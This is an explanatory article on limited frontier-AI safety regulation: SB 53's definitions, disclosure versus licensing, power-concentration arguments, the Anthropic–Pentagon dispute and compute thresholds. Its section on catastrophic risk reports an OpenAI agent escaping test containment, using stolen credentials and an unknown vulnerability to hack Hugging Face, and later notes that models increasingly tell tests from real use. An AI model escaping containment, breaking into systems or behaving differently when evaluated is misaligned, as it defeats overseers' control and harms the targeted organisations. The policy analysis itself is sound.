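# Limited AI Safety Regulation: Policies Against Catastrophic Risk That Avoid Concentrating Power, and Their Record

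## Catastrophic AI risk and the idea of limited regulation

Limited AI safety regulation refers to policies that aim to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe without giving any government or company broad control over the technology. Typical policies require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their claims. They mostly apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models near the limit of current ability. Some critics think the policies burden companies to prevent dangers that may never arise. Others agree that the dangers are real but think the policies are much too weak.

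### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition that matters most in American law comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, better known as SB 53. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of three parts in the incident:

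- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm that builds up slowly. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage but would not count, because no single incident reaches the threshold. The definition also appears to exclude a cyberattack in which human criminals closely direct the model's work.

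Developers' own tests have drawn more attention to biological attack than to any other danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how several developers added extra safeguards to new models released in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back.

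The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into external databases. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

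Loss of human control long looked like the most speculative of the three. In its full sense, the term means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would take. On July 21, OpenAI announced a milder incident, in which one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to hack into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges more than 80 escapes from containment, according to Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.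 OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the break-in.

### Why a developer may spend too little on prevention

A developer has its own reasons to avoid disaster, including lawsuits, lost customers and the conscience of its staff. The economic argument for regulation is that these reasons are too weak, given how much the rest of society has at stake.

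Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It would be worth up to $10 million a year to society. A developer that expects to pay only a fifth of the damage would value it at up to $2 million a year, and would reject it if it cost $5 million a year. Economists call the damage that falls on others an externality. It tends to be large when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and Bengio and colleagues think many AI harms fit that description. Courts may struggle to decide which design choice caused an injury, or how to divide the blame between the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it and the person who used it.

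Competition adds to the problem. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, so even managers who want to wait have a reason to hurry. Governments face similar pressure when they see AI as a contest between countries.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. These frameworks are developers' plans for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether these voluntary measures work over the long term. A company can also drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

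### The range of possible responses

The table lists governments' main options, ordered roughly by how much of the decision to train or release a model each one takes away from the developer.

| Response | What a developer must do | Who decides on training and release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Obey general law, such as the law on negligence, fraud and computer crime | The developer |
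| Disclosure duties | Publish safety plans and test results; report serious incidents | The developer |
| Outside checks | Let auditors or government testers examine models and claims | The developer, under observation |
| Binding safety standards | Meet set requirements, such as the ability to shut a model down | The developer, within legal limits |
| Temporary wait | Hold off on one activity for a fixed period | The law, until the period ends |
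| Licensing | Obtain official permission before training or releasing a model | A government agency |
| State-run project | Leave frontier development to a government programme | The government |
| Worldwide limit on computing power | Stay under a cap on training that governments agree and enforce together | The governments in the agreement |

The approach in the first row is less permissive than it looks. California's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. The attorney general wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, the court will have used general law to impose more on OpenAI than a disclosure statute normally would.

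California officials are also considering measures from the middle of the table. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a September 18, 2026 executive order in which Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors who work inside AI companies, and "kill switches" for models. As of mid-November, Moses found no rule that set a substantive standard that frontier models must meet before release.

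Licensing, a state-run project and a worldwide limit all permanently take decisions about AI development away from the developer. Supporters think nothing weaker will stop a reckless company. Opponents fear that whoever makes those decisions instead will gain power over the whole technology.

Another approach, resilience, protects the things an attacker would target, so it does not fit on this scale. A hospital that secures its computers is harder to attack with any model, whoever trained it. Thousands of organisations can do this kind of work, and it requires no authority over AI developers.

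### What makes a measure limited

A measure is limited if it is narrow in scope, is easy to undo, or relies on disclosure rather than permission. Many measures have more than one of these properties, and each property is a matter of degree.

A narrow measure applies to few companies or few dangers. SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties only on a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In the law's findings, the legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that models from those companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

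A reversible measure ends by itself, or leaves little behind when a legislature repeals it. In late 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked Congress to consider an example: an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable frontier models help to improve future ones. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports the request and the company's decision to delay its own next training run until January. Because the proposed wait is "initial", the rules for extending it matter. A 90-day wait is easy to undo if it lapses unless Congress votes again, but much harder to undo if an official can keep extending it.

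A transparency-based measure requires a developer to disclose what it does but lets the developer decide what to do. SB 53's publication duty is the standard example. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases a new model, summaries of its risk assessments. No official approves either document. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 does go a little beyond disclosure. A large developer must comply with its own framework, which the state can enforce, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

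A measure can have one of these properties without the others, so calling it limited explains little unless one also says in which respect. A permanent licensing rule for the three largest companies would be narrow, but it would still give an agency a veto over most frontier AI. Anthropic's proposed wait would be brief, though it would be a complete ban while it lasted.

Penalties produce the hardest borderline cases. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company under the heavier duties. If the maximum fine were a tenth of revenue instead, SB 53 would still be a disclosure law on paper. But a developer must publish its report by the day it releases the model, and if a misleading sentence could bring a fine of $50 million or more, its lawyers would want an official's assurance first. An official who can give or withhold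 that assurance can delay a release, which is most of what a licensing agency does. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Without such an exemption, a disclosure law with very large fines would be hard to call limited.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

A legislature that accepts all of this and wants to act must still decide when. The timing is difficult because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If a government acts early, it may lock in ineffective rules, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first.

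Regulating too early and waiting too long are both realistic mistakes. Some current rules use the amount of computing in training to decide which models deserve attention. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing when the models run, and a threshold that counts only training can miss those improvements. The early internet shows the danger of waiting. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself onto 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had pointed out the underlying weaknesses long before, but policymakers dealt with incidents one by one. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its security flaws were very costly to remove.

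That example comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The final version, published on June 17, 2025, set out eight principles, summarized as "trust but verify", and did not endorse any particular bill.

Developers know their models best, so the law should let them design their own methods of managing risk and require them to publish what they do. To verify that they manage risk well, the policy gives outside researchers legal protection to test models, lets employees report dangers without losing their jobs, and sets up a system for reporting harms that appear after release. Policymakers use this information to decide whether stronger rules are necessary, and they revise the thresholds as the technology changes. Acting early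 in this way does relatively little harm if the fears prove wrong, and it produces the evidence that a later, stronger law would need.

Bommasani and colleagues base their case for verification on two industries that disclosed less than they knew. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Energy companies modelled global warming with considerable accuracy from the 1960s to the 1980s but called the science uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication alone would not have exposed this conduct, though they do not accuse AI developers of it. Cigarette regulation is also a warning about weak first steps. The federal government required only one mildly worded line on each packet from 1966, and weaker federal regulation then blocked tougher action by the states.

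The authors reject the view that governments must wait for observed harm before acting, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They also ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53's exclusion of publicly available information follows the same logic.

The approach has support from people who usually distrust regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Worries about overreach are still reasonable. Published details can help attackers or competitors, and paperwork burdens small companies more than large ones. Early choices also tend to last, even under a disclosure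 law. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions on how to apply SB 53 to shape the state's management of AI risk for years.

The more serious weakness of "trust but verify" for catastrophic risk is that it works best when somebody already holds the facts. The tobacco companies had studies in their files, but an AI developer may have nothing comparable to disclose, because the science of testing models is immature and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. An honest company can therefore publish a reassuring result that is wrong, and an outside evaluator using the same methods may repeat the error. A policy of learning from incidents also assumes that small incidents will come before a large one and that governments will have time to respond in between. The Hugging Face break-in somewhat supports the first assumption. Ziosi and colleagues accept that further policy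 should follow SB 53, and they name AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge California still has to meet.

### Who makes the rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Because the leading developers do business across the country, a rule in one large state can change what a company does everywhere. The federal government tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress can override, or "preempt," state laws by passing a federal one. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, which also binds American companies that offer their models in Europe.

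## How regulation, or its absence, can concentrate power

Many opponents of AI safety regulation worry less about its cost than about who will control it. They fear that a law meant to prevent a catastrophe could put a general-purpose technology in the hands of a few officials and companies. Their argument has four premises:

1. If nobody may build a powerful model without permission, someone has to decide who gets permission.
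2. People use these models for almost everything, so whoever decides gains leverage over much of the economy and public life.
3. Large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so the rules protect the companies that already lead.
4. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that an official could use them to punish a company for something else.

The first two premises are mainly about licensing. The other two also apply to disclosure laws, though with less force.

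### Deciding who may build a model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that blackmailers can't use. A regulator who insists on safety would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the staff of the licensed companies would still have the full model.

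If AI became powerful enough to threaten a catastrophe, this difference in access could make a few groups stronger than any state. Everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the models, or to seek jobs in the companies and agencies that controlled them. The licensing board would choose which companies could get this access, and Howard thinks this could make the board "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

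Licensing would also be hard to enforce. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a malicious developer can ignore the requirement, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and more of them each year as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models at the time, took 384 chips and two months to train, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. They conclude that licensing would work for a few years at most before there were too many capable developers to police.

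Supporters of licensing can accept that estimate and still want the policy, because a three-year delay could save many lives if defenders need that long to prepare for cheap pathogen design. A government could also limit the monitoring by licensing only the most expensive training runs, which few companies can afford. But a dangerous ability stays dangerous after it becomes cheap. If the licensing threshold keeps rising to cover only the most expensive runs, models that can help design a pathogen will eventually fall below it. If the threshold stays fixed, universities and small companies will eventually need licenses too. A licensing agency must therefore either keep expanding the set of developers it regulates or accept that it is only delaying the danger.

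Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, especially in risky settings such as medicine, and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the risks come mainly from deployment. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this position, because OpenAI was still testing the agent and a rule about customers' use would not have applied to it. Howard could reply that testing is also a use, but then the regulation of use would have to extend inside the laboratory, where he did not want regulators to go.

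### Leverage and vague terms

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, worries most about what a government could do with authority over AI. In *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*, an essay he read on the podcast on March 11, 2026, he predicts that AI systems will eventually do almost all the work of soldiers, police officers and government advisers, so control over AI would amount to control over nearly everything.

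One of Patel's examples is surveillance. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. Having a model examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming about 1,000 tokens (the small units of data a model processes) per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. Much of this surveillance may already be legal, but until now the government has lacked the staff to do it.

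Patel doubts that any regulator could resist such a tool. An official could call a model manipulative because it tells users that the government's tariffs are misguided, treat a refusal to help with surveillance as a threat to national security, or treat a refusal of any other government order as an "autonomy risk". Patel compares the vocabulary of AI risk to a "fully loaded bazooka" that safety advocates are handing to a future leader. He prefers laws against specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and laws that limit the government's own use of AI. He concedes that some regulation may be inevitable and that coordination could reduce some of the danger, but he does not know how to design a regulator that a power-hungry leader would not want to capture.

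Legislators can answer part of this objection by writing tighter definitions. Criticism of tariffs falls far short of SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage. The law's closest equivalent to Patel's "autonomy risk" is its clause about a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An official might try to stretch that clause to cover a model that refuses orders, but would still have to explain how the refusal could foreseeably cause a disaster on that scale.

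SB 53's remedies also limit what an abusive official could do. The law does not let anyone block a model, and even a hostile attorney general could sue a developer only for breaking the disclosure rules or its own framework. The attorney general could still choose whom to sue for political reasons, but the capped penalties are too small to force a large developer to change a model's political answers. The attorney general has much more leverage in the public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

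### The cost of compliance

The third premise rests partly on the fact that the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Licensing adds a second barrier, because a newcomer needs permission before it can match the leaders. Howard expects the licensing board to end up serving the companies it regulates, which is known as regulatory capture.

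Kapoor and Narayanan describe several ways a concentrated market could itself be unsafe. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects may not find work anywhere. A few developers would decide what hundreds of millions of people can discuss with a chatbot. They would also have more influence over later laws, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

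A legislature can avoid much of the cost problem by exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California did for SB 53's heaviest duties. The burden then falls on the leading companies, which may even help their smaller rivals. An exemption helps competition less under a licensing system, because a small company that wants to catch up must eventually cross the threshold and apply for a license.

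### What happens without rules

The four premises show how regulation could concentrate power, but not that power would stay dispersed without it. Howard gives several reasons to expect that it would not. Companies with full access to the best models can use them to build better ones. Their products attract users, whose data improves the next model, and a company such as Google also owns its chips and data centres. Howard says regulation would make this worse, but these advantages all exist without a licensing law.

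*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also warns that power could gather "in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself" by default. It argues that this is not inevitable, because legislators and institutions can choose how to trade efficiency, safety and individual autonomy against one another. On this view, a legislature that declines to act is choosing to leave those trade-offs to the leading laboratories.

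Patel argues that competition will keep private power in check. He expects rivals to match today's best models within about 12 months, and he notes that the Pentagon could have gone to any of half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. But he says that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would be unacceptable for that organisation to be a private company. Much of his disagreement with supporters of stronger government control is therefore about how long one developer's lead can last. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking.

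Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, because companies, hospitals and governments change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. If so, drastic measures against superintelligence would do much more harm than good, and they recommend resilience instead. They describe this forecast as the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider plausible. The median is a sensible basis for most economic policy, but it is less helpful for catastrophic risk, where the concern is outcomes far worse than the median. A reader can share their forecast and still want some protection in case it is wrong.

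The government can also intervene without legislation. In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes how American officials gained influence over frontier models before they had formal authority to approve them. By his account, the government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to a restricted model through its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 series temporarily. When officials felt excluded from the decision about Anthropic's Fable 5, they imposed export controls that took it off the market. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

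The newsletter essay *Leviathan Waking* makes the same point about Fable. The administration's written policy left Anthropic free to release the model, and officials publicly encouraged it to, but a company already in a bitter dispute with the government would sensibly get its approval first. This is licensing in practice, without a published standard, a deadline or a right of appeal. A licensing statute could in principle provide all three, so it might leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

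### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's caution stems from a contract dispute with the U.S. Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

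Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Patel, who otherwise sides with Anthropic, thinks this was a reasonable ground for refusing to buy Claude. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink satellite service whenever Musk considered a war unjust, and says no military could depend on such a supplier.

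On February 24, 2026, Hegseth went beyond refusing to buy and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

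Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation in March was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. But a contractor who had read only Hegseth's announcement would have been safest dropping Anthropic altogether.

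The department made two designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. The court also found that the designation violated the statute behind it. Congress wrote that law to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law also required the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the government's records did not discuss what alternatives it had considered.

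The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the military installs it, and the government did not rebut this. Two days after signing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

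The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge to the other designation, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against court interference in how the military obtains vital AI technology during a conflict. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude as a national security risk covered by the law.

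The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes, although the courts disagreed about how far to trust the government's account. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

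### A procurement power in a debate about safety laws

Patel argues that if officials can do this with laws about suspicious components and wartime steel production, they should not be given a law designed to control AI. He calls Anthropic naive for supporting regulation that could give the same officials even more leverage over it. Other critics went further and accused the company of hypocrisy for asking for government oversight and then resisting the government. Wiblin (2026) rejects the charge in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. Wiblin replies that it matters how the government gets involved and on what terms. A company can consistently support a law that requires every developer to publish a safety plan and oppose an order that punishes one developer for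 its opinions.

The case is weak evidence against disclosure laws. Hegseth did not use a safety law, and repealing SB 53 would not have protected Anthropic from him. The powers he used let an official immediately exclude a single company, while a disclosure law applies the same duties to every developer above a threshold and excludes nobody. Disclosure laws do pose a more indirect danger, because they require developers to report their own failures to the government, and an official who wanted to blacklist a company could cite those reports as justification.

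The dispute is stronger evidence about how to write any law that gives officials power over AI companies. In California, the judge could check the government's conduct against the written definition of an adversary and the required steps. But written limits depend on the judges who apply them, and the Washington court accepted a similar designation of Anthropic. Delay also helps the government. Anthropic won a preliminary order in California on March 26 but waited five more months for the final ruling, and it has been under the second designation throughout. A smaller company might have given in before any judge heard its case.

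### Leicht's case for dividing the power

Leicht assumes that governments will assert control over frontier AI. States have always tried to keep a monopoly on violence, and models that can attack critical infrastructure threaten that monopoly. AI is also easier to control than the printing press was, because it depends on large data centres, scarce chips and investors who need the government's goodwill. He thinks nobody can prevent government control, so he wants to divide the resulting power among several institutions before one of them has all of it.

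Leicht is especially concerned about the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of defining which models are a matter for national security officials. It also creates a nominally voluntary arrangement in which the government sees new models before anyone else and has four weeks to examine them. Leicht expects officials to discover that they can delay a release by testing slowly. Once the important information is classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders will have no way to show that the agencies are wrong.

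His proposals would spread authority in three directions. Within the executive branch, he wants civilian bodies such as CAISI to stay involved because Congress and the public can see more of what they do. He also suggests an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but cannot regulate anyone. The investigator could tell the rest of the government what went wrong in an AI incident, so that the intelligence agencies would not be the only ones who knew.

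Second, Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, and thinks the best candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. A slower process might produce a better law, but he fears that officials will accumulate too much power in the meantime. Congress also tends to give the executive more authority when it legislates in a crisis, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

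Finally, he wants independent evaluators to do much of the testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research took on the job of examining what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If groups like these become better than the NSA at testing models, the intelligence agencies will find it harder to argue that testing has to happen in secret.

Leicht admits that none of this would stop a government determined to take control. He is relying on his impression that many officials do not want responsibility for AI and would be glad to share it. That may be true of most of them, but Hegseth sought a confrontation, and the law's consultation requirements did little to slow him down. Leicht also does not discuss how dividing authority can increase the total power over a developer. If three agencies can each delay a release, the developer has to satisfy all three, even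 though no single agency holds all of that power. Leicht's plan works best when the additional institutions can investigate, publish and object but have no veto.

### Five questions to ask of any measure

These disputes suggest five questions for judging how much power a proposal would create. The table applies them to SB 53, to the supply-chain statute that Hegseth used in the California case, and to a licensing system of the kind Howard opposes.

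| Question | SB 53 | Supply-chain designation | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can an official forbid? | No model or training run; the state can seek penalties for violations | A company's sales for national security systems | Training or releasing a model |
| On what standard? | The disclosure duties in the law and the developer's own framework | A risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Safety standards that the agency adopts or enforces |
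| To whom does it apply? | Every developer above fixed thresholds | A supplier that the secretary selects | Anyone who wants to build a model above the threshold |
| How is it undone? | The legislature repeals it, or Congress overrides it | The secretary withdraws it or a court strikes it down; Anthropic's had no end date | The legislature repeals it, though by then rivals may have left the market |
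| Who checks the official? | Courts, because the attorney general has to sue | Courts, usually after the harm has begun; congressional committees receive notice | Courts and the legislature, if the law provides for prompt review |

A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. A licensing agency with precise standards, short deadlines and quick appeals would have great power over the industry as a whole. But it might find it harder to punish a single company for its opinions than would a defense secretary who can blacklist one supplier immediately.

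## Deciding which companies and models are covered

A fixed threshold keeps a safety law narrow and gives officials little say over whom it covers. But lawmakers cannot measure a model's danger directly, so they use substitutes, usually the amount of computing that went into the model and the size of its developer. Both are imperfect, and the computing test is becoming less useful every year.

### The tests in current law

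California's SB 53 combines the two tests mentioned earlier, with thresholds of 10^26 training operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and $500 million in yearly revenue. A company that has trained or started training a model above the first threshold is a frontier developer, and one that also passes the revenue test is a *large* frontier developer. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, smaller frontier developers have to produce only a less demanding report on each new model.

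According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count of training operations includes the first round of training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 x 10^25 operations and calling the rest of the training an "update".

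New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same two thresholds. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 instead measured a company by its spending on computing for frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the Californian pattern and reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers.

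The European Union's rules cover more companies and models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties on testing, security and incident reporting. Both thresholds apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

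| Law | Model test | Company test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | The legislature |
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 operations, as a guide | None | The Commission |
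| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |

The laws also have to deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. Suppose a startup spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and alter) whose original training took 2 x 10^26 operations. The combined total is above California's threshold, but SB 53 seems to leave the startup out, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing that developer itself used. The EU's guidelines explicitly give a company that modifies a model the duties of a developer only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did.

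### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate the computing behind a model from two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

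A model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would take an estimated 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (5 x 10^13), or 6 x 10^25, operations to train. That is below the thresholds in California and New York but six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 x 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold.

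The formula covers only the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers thought later stages took 10 to 20 percent of a developer's total training budget. At 20 percent, the total for the 200-billion-parameter model would rise to 7.5 x 10^25 operations, still below California's threshold. The law would apply only if later stages reached 40 percent of the total.

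Deciding what to count in the total is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, training runs that fail and restart, or experiments that add nothing to the final model. The EU counts the computing used to generate artificial data. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing that customers use might count as training. Regulators can settle these questions, but two states could settle them differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

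Developers can also deliberately stay under the compute threshold. A company that planned a training run of 1.05 x 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 percent and still get a model that is almost as capable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that some observers worry the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" of this kind. The revenue threshold is harder to game, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety plan.

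### How the line ages

A threshold of 10^26 operations made sense as a rough marker for the models that would come after GPT-4, but developers have since learned to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 x 10^25 in a year and 2.8 x 10^24 in two. It will fall below the EU's lower threshold in about 15 months.

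The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends SB 53's limited scope, assumes slower progress, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the same ability would still need 5.9 x 10^25 operations after a year, and the requirement would take more than four years to fall to the EU's line. Image classifiers improved at close to that rate in the 2010s, so it may be a poor guide to language models. But even the Reason Foundation concludes that legislators will have to update the threshold repeatedly.

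The sixfold figure is uncertain too. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, researchers compare the trend in models' abilities with data on their training compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains. For many commercial models, the compute data are outsiders' estimates. If those estimates have overstated compute by a growing margin, efficiency has improved even faster than sixfold a year.

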